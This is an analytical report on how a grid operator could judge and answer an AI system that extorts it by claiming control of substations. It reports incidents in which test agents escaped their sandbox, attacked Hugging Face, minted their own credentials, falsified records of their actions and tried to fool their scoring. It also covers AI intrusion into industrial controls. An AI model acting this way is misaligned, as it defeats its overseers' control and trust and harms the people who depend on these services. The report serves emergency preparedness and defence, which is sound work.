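# How to respond when an AI system shows that it controls critical infrastructure

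## The situation and the four choices

Critical infrastructure means the equipment and organisations that supply a society with electricity, water, fuel, transport and communications. Computers run most of it, and for years criminals and governments have interrupted services by taking over those computers. A newer worry is that an AI system could do this on its own initiative, against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and then use its control to bargain. Researchers would call this loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

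The following case is invented. A transmission operator, the company that runs a region's high-voltage grid, has forty substations. These are fenced sites where lines meet and where breakers can cut a line off from the rest. An AI system sends the control room a message naming two substations and a time. At that time the breakers at both sites open, and ten minutes later they close. The AI then claims to control all forty substations in the same way. It threatens to black out the region in 48 hours unless the operator agrees not to interfere with certain remote accounts on the operator's systems or with the power supply of one data centre.

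### Why show power before using it

The AI gives up surprise when it opens the breakers. The operator may not have known before then that anything was in its systems, and it now has two days to search. An intruder that only wanted a blackout would skip the warning. This one gives a warning because anybody can write to a utility and claim to control its substations, but breakers that open at a time named in advance are hard to explain as a fault. Reclosing the breakers matters as much as opening them. The operator would have nothing to save by complying if the blackout had already happened, so the AI has to keep most of the harm in reserve. This is a *demonstration*, a limited and deliberate act meant to make a larger threat believable.

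The rest of the vocabulary comes from the study of conflict between states. A *threat* is a declared intention to do harm if the target does not behave as the threatener wants. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat in 1960, and *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) builds on his distinction. *Deterrence* is a threat meant to keep the target from acting, while *compellence* is meant to make the target do something or stop something it is already doing.

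By Sechser's rules, the AI's ultimatum is mostly deterrence, though it sounds like compellence. His collection of 210 episodes of compellent threats between states excludes those in which the challenger had already seized what it wanted and demanded only to keep it. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet and warning each other off, and either side could have complied by doing nothing. The AI likewise already has its accounts and electricity. If the operator's engineers had begun closing those accounts when the message came, the same words would be an order to stop, which is compellence. Sechser acknowledges that the same threat can look deterrent to one party and compellent to the other.

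Scholars generally expect compelling a target to act to be harder than deterring it from acting, partly because giving way humiliates the target and partly because it invites the next demand. A request to be left alone avoids some of that resistance, though an intruder that keeps its access can always come back and ask for more. Because the request only requires inaction, an operator who spends the 48 hours in meetings has complied without deciding to.

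A threat works only if it comes with an *assurance*, a promise, stated or implied, that the harm will not follow if the target complies. (Sechser uses the same word for nearly the opposite thing, the certainty of attack if the target refuses.) Write *p* for the chance of a blackout if the operator refuses and *q* for the chance if it complies. Compliance reduces the risk by *p* − *q*. If the AI would black out the region in either case, *q* equals *p* and complying does not reduce the risk at all. Unless the operator has some reason to think that compliance will keep it safe, a more frightening demonstration raises *q* along with *p*, so it gives the operator no more reason to comply. Sechser notes that some scholars think the American ultimatum to Iraq in 2003 lacked any assurance, because they believe the Bush administration meant to invade whatever Iraq replied. In the grid case the assurance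 is only implied, and the AI could still open the breakers the day after the operator complied.

### How an intruder reaches a breaker

*Operational technology* (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. In a substation, OT includes protective relays, which trip a breaker when they sense an electrical fault. Staff in a distant control room watch and command the equipment through software called SCADA. Opening a breaker is a normal command in such a system, so the AI can do it without breaking anything once it gets into a position from which the equipment will accept its commands.

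An AI system could get into that position in several ways. One is through an office network, which often connects to OT because planners and managers want readings from the plant. The consultancy Booz Allen tested that kind of path on an isolated mock factory with real controllers and the layered network zones of a working plant. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that one AI model found a single SCADA gateway with live, authenticated sessions to fourteen OT devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Whoever held the gateway could command all fourteen and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. A claim to control forty substations is therefore not absurd on its face, since control of one machine in the control centre might be enough.

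Attackers can also get in through vendors, because many customers run the same supplier's software. Pylas (2026) reports in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* that some British meat suppliers found their fridges had warmed up overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets across Europe use. Some controllers are also connected directly to the internet. In the blog post *Time To Get Prepared?*, Snyder gives a second-hand account of a 19 August 2026 warning from five American agencies that attackers were aiming AI-generated scripts at a type of Siemens controller common in power and water plants.

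Defenders cannot scan and patch all this as they would an office network. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, points out that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so testing or upgrading it may interrupt the service, and even a failed attack can do the same.

### The four choices, and who can make them

*Concession* is giving the AI all or part of what it demands, which here means leaving the accounts open and the data centre supplied. *Refusal* is declining the demand and accepting the risk that the AI carries out its threat. The third choice is to try to take away the AI's means of disruption. The operator cuts the substations off from all other networks while staff keep the power flowing (*isolation*), then removes the intruder and rebuilds the computers from copies known to be clean (*restoration*). *Preemptive shutdown* is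 stopping part of the service, or the systems the AI is using, before the deadline, on the reasoning that a planned outage does less damage than one the AI chooses.

These overlap. Isolation closes the remote accounts, which is exactly what the AI has forbidden, so an operator that isolates has also refused.

The operator can take most of the technical steps itself. It can disable accounts, cut network links, send crews to the substations, rebuild servers and open its own breakers, including those that feed the data centre. It has no power to search that data centre, seize the machines in it or order the AI's developer to stop running the model, and it can do nothing about a copy in another country. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, ranks the measures against a hostile AI by severity. The mildest are closer monitoring and targeted isolation, which a company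 can largely manage. The more severe measures are shutting down whole networks and denying the AI computing power, together with other governments. The most severe is deliberately shutting down power and production, with catastrophic side effects that a government would accept only to prevent something worse. He argues that preparing for these steps requires authority at the level of national security. The most severe step would also cause the harm that the AI is threatening in the grid case, on a larger scale.

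The developer is a third party that may be able to stop the model or trace what it did. Somani and colleagues want developers to prepare quick, flexible containment measures. They also found no clear thresholds in AI companies' published safety frameworks for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. An operator and a ministry might have to spend part of the AI's 48-hour deadline settling who decides.

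### How real the premise is in late 2026

The strongest evidence about break-ins comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests AI models. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without planting a way in, and told the models only to take administrative control of the research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's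 hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and no security team was watching or responding. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services sooner than AISI intended. Despite its name, Zero Energy imitates a commercial research firm, not a utility. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But given the security practices the NCSC usually sees, he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models, acting alone, could compromise a portion of British company networks.

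The evidence for OT is more modest. Booz Allen's models met all eight of the firm's goals, and one model took a little over 16 minutes to get from breaching the outer defences to issuing its first actions in the control zone. The models relied mainly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, and they paused for human approval before anything physical moved. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, and three produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts. These were only plans on paper, based on information that Frenos supplied. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Nobody has publicly shown an AI getting from the open internet to the circuit breakers of a utility whose staff are actively defending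 it.

AI agents have also carried out real intrusions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That same month the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, an extortion attack in which an AI agent broke into a server, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and wrote the ransom note itself. A person had still set up the operation and picked the victim (Сизов, *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*, 2026). In November Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had built agents that attacked French websites, finding and exploiting software flaws with no human involvement (Inshe TV, *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку*, 2026).

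Over roughly the same months, attackers also disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states and knocked a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI. The closest case is an intrusion in Mexico, where an attacker used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to identify a water-sector management interface. There is no evidence that the attacker reached the controls behind it.

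As of early December 2026, no published case is known of an AI backing a demand with control of infrastructure. This is limited evidence, because a utility that had received such a threat would have good reasons to keep quiet. But known extortion cases also suggest that none has occurred. The security firm Orange Cyberdefense counted about 7,500 extortion attacks in the first nine months of 2026, and among the incidents its team analysed it found none that an AI had run from start to finish, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, which relays a Financial Times analysis. After a run of American outages in November, the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's belief that a superintelligence might be responsible, but investigators and the companies gave other explanations. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* lists these, including a router installation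 and a software bug.

### How an AI differs from a criminal gang

Most knowledge about extortion comes from cases where people extort other people. A gang's aim is usually clear, because it wants money and will settle for a certain amount. Arutz Sheva's *כך ניסו האקרים רוסים לסחוט חצי מיליון דולר מחברה ישראלית* describes a case in which Russian hackers asked an AI agent how much an Israeli company could afford, demanded $500,000 on its advice, and were then told that such attacks normally cost $60,000 to $80,000. Both sides knew they were negotiating over money. The AI in the grid case asks for accounts and electricity, which are means to an end the operator does not know. The operator therefore cannot tell whether the demand is all the AI wants or preparation for a larger one.

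Copying also makes a hostile AI harder to stop than a gang, whose members the police can arrest and whose machines they can seize. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI a government has contained may have left dormant clones on other devices, and may restart itself once the containment relaxes. There also won't always be a developer to call. Haigh expects models that anyone can download and run to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

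Speed favours the AI, but by different amounts in different cases. The JadePuffer agent repaired a failed login in 31 seconds, and Booz Allen's figure of 16 minutes would leave a human defender almost no time to step in. Zero Energy, a harder target, took GPT-6.2 Astra most of a day. Even so, three runs of median length would fit into the 48 hours, and the AI can keep widening its access while the operator decides how to answer.

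There is also no person to arrest, so the threat of prison, which can deter human extorters within reach of the law, does not apply. At first the operator may not know whether an AI is acting on its own or people are behind it. When attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, the prime minister called the attack AI-enabled but did not say whether an agent had carried it out or had only helped human hackers (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). A gang might well pose as a rogue AI if it thought an opponent with no fear of prison would frighten a utility into paying faster.

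An AI is more vulnerable than a gang in one respect. A gang can black out a region from abroad without losing its own power, but an AI needs computers, network links and electricity to keep running. Gruetzemacher calls these its survival dependencies, and the AI in the grid case has named one of them in its demand. Unless the data centre has its own generators, or copies of the AI are running somewhere else, the blackout it threatens could shut it down.

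## Judging what the demonstration proves

The breakers at both substations have opened and closed on schedule. Before choosing a response, the operator wants to know whether the AI caused it, how many other substations it can reach, whether it can still reach any of them, and whether it is acting for itself or for somebody else. Engineers can often answer the first question in hours, but the last may take months. The last question still matters, because researchers at the think tank RAND found that people's preferred response depends on whom they blame.

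### Whether the AI opened the breakers

The best evidence is the message, because it named the places and the time in advance. Suppose each substation has four unplanned breaker openings a year. A year contains 52,560 ten-minute windows, so the chance that both named sites would open by accident in the window the AI picked is about 1 in 170 million. The true chance is higher because a storm can trip two sites at once, but on a calm day coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

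A claim made afterwards is much weaker evidence. At the same rate, forty substations have 160 unplanned openings a year, and anybody can take credit for one of them. The officials and commentators who suspected a superintelligence after November's American outages had no message of this kind to cite.

An accurate forecast shows that the sender knew what would happen, but not that the sender caused it. Grid operators routinely open breakers for maintenance, and an intruder that could read the work schedule could announce an opening that staff had already planned. Checking the schedule takes minutes. An employee with a grievance could also have opened the breaker by hand.

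The equipment's own records can separate most of these cases. Protective relays and event recorders in a substation log each breaker operation, typically to the millisecond. An engineer can usually tell from those logs whether the breaker tripped on an electrical fault or was operated by remote command or by somebody at the panel. Somebody has to copy the logs from the device itself, because the operator no longer trusts the network, and an intruder placed like the one in Booz Allen's mock factory could falsify what it shows. Driving to the site and copying the logs takes a few hours, compared with minutes over the network. Somebody then has to compare the copies with what the control room saw.

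AI agents have already faked records of their own conduct. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that agents falsified actions in about 7% of them, so that the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

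If the AI's message arrives a few hours before the breakers move, the operator can post a technician at each named site and record the network traffic with equipment that has never been connected to the suspect systems. The technician can see whether anybody touches the panel, and the recording may show which machine sent the command.

### How many substations it controls

A real demonstration of control over one system can be weak evidence of control over others. On 7 April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway. About 500 litres of water a second ran out for some four hours before anybody noticed. The riverbed could carry roughly 20,000 litres a second, and nobody was hurt. The intruders had apparently used an internet-accessible control panel with a weak password. A video of the panel, carrying the name of a pro-Russian group, appeared on the messaging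 service Telegram. That August the head of Norway's security service, Beate Gangås, blamed pro-Russian hackers and said such acts are meant to show what the attackers can do. The intruders had shown that they could control one poorly protected dam, but the video was no evidence that they could open a valve at another.

In the grid case the AI has opened breakers at two sites of its own choosing and claims forty. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives a way to work out how far the operator should believe it. Let W be the hypothesis that the AI has wide control, meaning all or nearly all of the forty substations, and let D be the demonstration. Suppose the engineers would have put the probability of W at 0.2 beforehand. Suppose too that they would expect such a demonstration with probability 0.9 if the AI has wide control and 0.3 if it does not.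 Then

P(W | D) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

The demonstration is three times as likely if the AI has wide control as if it doesn't, so it raises the odds of wide control from 1:4 to 3:4, or a 43% chance. The AI is still more likely than not to be exaggerating, but any utility would treat that chance of a hostile intruder being able to shut off service to the region as an emergency.

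All three inputs are guesses, and changing them changes the answer. A starting figure of 0.05 would give 0.14, and 0.5 would give 0.75. The longest experience of setting such a starting figure comes from nuclear extortion in the United States. In 1970 a 14-year-old boy wrote a letter threatening to destroy Orlando, Florida, with a hydrogen bomb unless the city paid $1 million. He included a drawing of a bomb that a military expert thought might work, and the Atomic Energy Commission could not say for certain that no bomb material was missing.

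After a threat against Boston in 1974, the government set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), whose scientists look for hidden bombs with radiation detectors. Searching a city is slow and hard to keep quiet, so from the late 1970s a group coordinated by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied the threat messages first. Physicists asked whether the device described would work, other specialists asked whether the writer could plausibly carry out the plan, and psychologists looked for signs of resolve in the wording. By one widely quoted count, NEST heard of 125 nuclear threats from 1975 on and responded to 30, and all of them were false alarms.

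One extortionist of the period did send proof. In 1979 the manager of a General Electric fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, received a sample of uranium powder with a demand for $100,000. The powder was genuine. The sender worked at the plant and had stolen about 66 kilograms of it. But analysts could tell from the sample that it was low-enriched reactor fuel, which cannot make a bomb.

The record of nuclear threats supports assigning a very low initial probability that a threat is real when it comes with no demonstration. That record is a poor guide once breakers have opened, because almost none of the 125 threats came with anything comparable. Some threats to flood a company's website with traffic, a more common form of extortion, have been empty, but others have been real.

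Tracing the path of the command, if the operator can do it, is more useful than arguing about the starting figure. Suppose engineers find that the two substations share an old remote-access device that the other 38 lack. The demonstration then fits an intruder who controls just two sites, and the estimate should fall well below 0.43. If the command came through the control-room system that serves all forty, the estimate should rise sharply. Random inspections of substations would then be misleading, because crews might find clean equipment everywhere. An intruder in the control room does not need to leave anything in the field.

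### Why a second test is tempting and dangerous

The AI chose the two substations, so they could be the only two it controls. The operator could remove that advantage by choosing the next one. Suppose an AI without wide control holds six substations, including the two it has shown. The operator picks one of the other 38 at random and tells the AI to open that substation's breakers at a set time. Assume an AI with wide control succeeds with probability 0.9. An AI with six substations succeeds only if the operator picks one of its remaining four, which has a probability of about 0.1.

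The estimate rises from 0.43 to 0.87 if the breakers open and falls to 0.08 if they stay closed. A second demonstration at sites the AI selects would be much weaker evidence, because an intruder with six substations could stage it almost as easily as one with forty. For example, if the probability of a successful demonstration were 0.9 with forty substations and 0.8 with six, the estimate would only rise from 0.43 to 0.46.

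But the operator would be asking a hostile intruder to cut off power to its customers. A breaker may fail to reclose, and losing one more site at a busy hour can overload the lines around it, so the test itself could start a blackout. The operator's request would also put people who depend on electricity for medical equipment at home at risk.

The result may also be wrong. By naming a substation, the operator tells the AI which one to target next. Booz Allen's 16-minute intrusion suggests that the AI might be able to take over that substation between the request and the deadline. If it can, the 0.1 in the calculation is far too low, and success shows only that the AI works fast. Silence is also hard to interpret, because an AI with wide control might decline to avoid exposing another of its ways in.

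An operator who asks for a demonstration also shows the AI that only doubt about its reach is keeping the operator from complying. The AI could respond with something larger than the operator asked for. The operator could instead ask for a harmless fact, such as a setting stored in a relay at a site the operator names. This wouldn't interrupt anyone's supply, but it would prove only that the AI can read from the site, and many intruders can read from equipment they can't command.

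### Whether it still has that control

The AI had control when the breakers opened, but it may not have control a day later, because engineers can now look for the path it used. They know the two sites and the exact minute, and can work backwards to the machine and the account that sent the command.

Scholars of cyber conflict call this the cyber commitment problem (Gartzke and Lindsay, *The Cyber Commitment Problem and the Destabilization of Nuclear Deterrence*). Gartzke and Lindsay's earlier paper, *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), contrasts hacking with nuclear weapons. A state can display its missiles because its rivals can do little about them, and the display makes its threats more believable. But a state that reveals how it can break into a rival's command system invites the rival to fix the weakness. They conclude that such operations are "best used rather than threatened".

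One example is CANOPY WING, an alleged American Cold War programme for disrupting Soviet military communications. The Soviets would eventually have recovered and changed the systems that the plan relied on, so the United States would have had only one chance to use it. A partial demonstration would have wasted that chance.

Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that access is temporary, because any software update or change of settings may close it. They quote General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, as saying that his organisation's tools rarely last six months. They also judge an attacker's ability to build new access during a crisis to be "highly limited". If the same is true of the AI, the operator should expect its reach to shrink over the 48 hours.

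An article in War on the Rocks, also carried by Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes that a state could deliberately reveal one weakness it has found in a rival's systems. The victim can check that the weakness is real and revise its view of what else the challenger may have. This works for an intruder with many ways in, because it can lose one and still have others. But an intruder with only one way in might do the same if it had no better use for it.

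A utility also cannot always fix a weakness as soon as it learns of it, since it may need to plan an outage before updating a controller. The commitment problem is therefore probably milder in a substation than in an office, where staff can often fix a flaw the same day. Staff can cancel a stolen account quickly anywhere, but the AI has forbidden them to do so.

All of this assumes that new ways in take a long time to find. The best public evidence on this for AI comes from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents (copies of a model that work on their own with software tools) try to break into target programs through a specified flaw. The agents ran in sealed-off environments, and most of their contact with the outside went through an internal store of software packages. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the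 targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. According to METR, the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the sequence of events. On 26 June agents took administrator control of the package store. An alert the next day led responders to the activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the store crashed under the volume of the agents' traffic. On 5 July responders discovered how deep the compromise went, took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found, and it restarted the tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again, and within a day they were using a separate, previously unknown flaw.

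OpenAI's repairs therefore held for about two days, and agents were running for only one of them. Borghard and Lonergan's assumption was false in that case.

But the agents had advantages that an intruder in a utility would lack. They were already inside OpenAI's network, and the company kept starting new ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or did not act on, so nobody was yet defending against the agents as adversaries. The incident also involved ordinary computer systems. Borghard and Lonergan point out that industrial networks are usually harder to enter because they tend to be closed and run unusual protocols, although they add that this may be changing as utilities connect them to office systems.

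A later episode is more relevant to *retained access*, the control an intruder still has after the demonstration, including through entry points the defender has not found. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used it to create new administrator credentials for themselves. They did not need a hidden program on the machine, so a search for malicious software would have found nothing to remove.

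An operator looking for retained access has to list every account, key and remote connection, compare equipment settings with trusted copies, and watch for attempts to use cancelled credentials. This normally takes days or weeks, though AI can speed up part of it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI agents worked through more than 17,000 logged events in hours, work it would have expected to take days. Commercial AI models had refused the task because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used a downloadable model on its own machines, and it advises other defenders to have one ready. Even if the search finds nothing, there may still be another way in, and an operator with a 48-hour deadline has to plan as though there is.

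### An AI on its own, or people using one

By 8 July the agents had set up an improvised message board in the package store, where they could leave one another notes and files. METR counted about 1,200 agents on it and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of these ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet, then used weaknesses in the company's data-processing system to get further in. An agent first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July. OpenAI found that the agents went from one compromised component to administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

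When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had correctly worked out that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know who was behind it or which model was involved. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. The agents actually came from a leading AI company's own safety testing, with some safeguards deliberately turned off.

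OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led its staff to suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own network that had no apparent link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and they contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

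The earliest action Hugging Face recovered dates from 9 July, so attribution took eleven days. It came a week after the attack ended, even though both companies had detailed logs and were willing to compare them. At Bremanger, the Norwegian authorities took four months to name anyone publicly.

Investigators also had trouble working out what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI gave the same explanation on 21 July. METR, which had access to the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many of them already believed their tasks were impossible and had found a way to generate the right answers. They thought a second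 check would catch them, but OpenAI had never switched it on.

METR's account covers little before 7 July, and METR used AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read most of the material. Still, if experts who had the intruders' own reasoning could revise their explanation of the motive a month later, a utility with two breaker logs and a threatening message should not be confident that it understands the AI's aim.

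The Hugging Face case is also hard to classify as either an AI acting alone or people using one. People set the agents a hacking task and removed some safeguards, but nobody told the agents to attack another company. METR found that they recognised this as outside their task and did it anyway. For an operator, the useful question is whether anyone can call the AI off. OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew they were responsible.

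Some evidence is available from outside. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from a period of four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds around the clock, a pace that indicates software. A LessWrong post, *Further public evidence of the OpenAI Huggingface attack*, noted that the intruder had openly labelled its control scripts as control scripts, which is more typical of hacking exercises than of real attacks. Clues like these can show that software carried out the actions, and perhaps where it learned its habits, but not whether a person started it.

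The AI's behaviour offers another kind of clue. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven indicators that an AI is escaping control:

- scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its operators did not intend
- manipulating people
- deception
- acting to avoid shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that it learned wrongly in training
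- drifting away from its intended behaviour over time

These indicators come with a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, and three or more indicators in a single case is one mark of level 4. The AI in the grid case shows at least two, since it wants its data centre's power supply protected and has taken accounts that nobody gave it. If it also hid its presence from the people running it, that would be a third indicator.

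The indicators work best for a developer who can examine the model and its records. A utility sees only what the intruder chooses to send, and a gang that had read them could write a demand to match. The demand is somewhat harder to fake than the style of the message, because it has to name something the sender wants. A gang posing as an AI would eventually have to ask for money or for something it could sell. If the intruder asks only for accounts and electricity, even when offered other things, it is more likely that the intruder is an AI acting for itself. But a hostile state that wanted lasting access to the grid might ask for much the same.

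The operator can probably get an answer fastest from the AI developers. In the first hour, it can send them the times, account names and network addresses from its logs and ask each one to search its own records. OpenAI and Hugging Face found a match between their records on the same day that OpenAI shared the right credentials. If somebody has downloaded the model and runs it privately, no developer will have records to search.

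## Conceding to the demand

An operator that sees a 43% chance that a hostile intruder controls its whole grid may find the AI's terms easy to accept. It would leave some accounts alone and keep supplying a data centre. Nobody would lose power, and the operator might assume it could change its mind the following week, but whether it could depends on which part of the demand it grants.

### What the AI might ask for

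An AI could demand money, computing power, continued access to the operator's systems, or a promise that nobody will shut it down. Some of these concessions are harder to take back than others, and some strengthen the AI more.

| Demand | Can the operator take it back? | Does it strengthen the intruder? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Rarely, once the payment has gone through | Only through what the AI can buy with it |
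| Computing power | The machines, yes; what the AI did with them, no | Yes, directly |
| Continued access | Only if the AI has not made new ways in | Yes, and against this operator in particular |
| Not being shut down | Yes, while somebody else controls the switch | Mainly by giving it time |

Paying money does the least damage to the grid itself, because the utility keeps the same breakers and staff and the intruder gains no more control over them. But an AI could use the money to rent computers from a company that doesn't know who its customer is. If the operator provides computing power instead, the AI doesn't need to rent it. An operator that lends the AI a thousand servers for a week gets the servers back, but it cannot recall any copies of the AI that were sent elsewhere.

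Letting the AI keep its access is worse, because it can turn a bluff into a real threat. Suppose the AI claims to control 40 substations but controls only six. While its accounts still work, it can take over more of the other 34. If the operator concedes to avoid a regional blackout that the AI cannot yet cause, the concession helps the AI gain the ability to cause it.

Leaving the AI running is easier to reverse. An operator that guarantees the data centre's electricity for three days can still cut the power on the fourth, although the AI may have copied itself to other sites by then. The operator could not honestly give a permanent guarantee, because the government or the AI's developer might shut the system down anyway.

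The ultimatum in the grid case covers both electricity and accounts. An operator that wants to offer something could guarantee the electricity until a stated hour and promise nothing about the accounts.

### What ransomware victims got for their money

The largest record of people paying intruders comes from ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files, steal copies of them, or both. A victim who pays for a key to unlock the files soon finds out whether it works. A victim can also pay for a promise to delete the stolen copies, but has no way to check that the criminals have done so.

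Promises to delete stolen data have a poor record. In February 2024 police from several countries took over the servers of LockBit, then a leading ransomware group, and found data that it had promised paying victims it would delete. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, many lawyers and incident responders had recommended paying LockBit. They reasoned that a group that lived on ransoms had a strong financial motive to keep its word. For years the data of paying victims rarely appeared in public, which seemed to support this reasoning even though LockBit had kept the data.

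A second group can also hold copies of the stolen data. In June 2026 a new group called Icarus broke into Klue, a software supplier, and took millions of sales records belonging to Klue's customers. Somebody reportedly paid to have the records deleted. It then emerged that a separate criminal group had kept samples of the data and the names of the victims, so the customers could still be extorted.

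UnitedHealth paid about $22 million after a ransomware attack in February 2024 on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments for much of the United States. ALPHV, the group that had supplied the ransomware, kept the whole sum and disappeared. The partner that had carried out the break-in said that it had not received its share and that it still had the data. In April another group, RansomHub, demanded a second payment and published samples of the data.

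Extortionists sometimes cannot deliver what they promise, even if they want to. In January 2020 a gang stopped answering one of Coveware's clients for several weeks. When it resumed contact, it said that a virus had made the whole team ill and that it no longer had enough people to negotiate or provide what it had offered. Coveware thought this was an excuse at the time, but later concluded that the virus was probably COVID-19.

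The AI in the grid case is offering something much closer to a gang's promise to delete stolen files than to a decryption key. The operator would be conceding to prevent a blackout, and on any day without one, it couldn't tell whether the AI was keeping its promise or waiting for a better moment to attack. The AI can copy its credentials as easily as a gang copies files. Another copy of the AI might also hold those credentials and either not know of the agreement or not feel bound by it.

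Many victims still pay, though the published rates are hard to compare because each source counts different victims. Coveware reports that the share of its clients who paid fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026, and that the share was 15% among clients who had suffered only data theft. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that under 30% of victims paid in 2025 and that payments totaled about $820 million, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) puts the rate much higher, at 48%.

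Most of that difference comes from the denominator. Sophos surveyed 2,158 organisations that ransomware had hit, but the 48% applies only to the 1,214 whose data the attackers managed to encrypt. About 583 organisations therefore paid, or 27% of those surveyed, which is close to the Chainalysis figure. Energy companies and utilities with encrypted data paid at about the average rate. Coveware's 15% applies to victims who could still use their files and so had less reason to pay.

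The 48% figure is also a poor measure of whether paying works. It counts victims who chose the survey answer "we paid ransom and got data back", and those who paid and got nothing had no obvious answer to choose. Coveware and Sophos both have a commercial interest in the subject. Coveware handles extortion cases for victims and belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software, while Sophos sells security products and monitoring.

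An operator that expects to bargain the price down may not succeed. Sophos also found that, among 507 victims who disclosed both the first demand and what they paid, 51% paid less than the demand, but 18% paid more.

### Why a stronger intruder makes a weaker promise

Gangs have some reason to keep their word, because they want future victims to pay. Scholars of international conflict have studied the harder case of a powerful opponent that makes a threat and has little to lose by breaking its word. As before, *p* is the chance of the harm if the target refuses, and *q* is the chance of the harm if the target complies.

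In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro measured how people judge threats and the assurances that go with them. In March 2018 they gave 1,028 American adults an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan, and threatens to put pressure on American forces in the region if the United States refuses. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States was militarily superior in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had come back to demand more. Respondents then estimated how likely China was to act if the United States refused, and how likely if it gave way.

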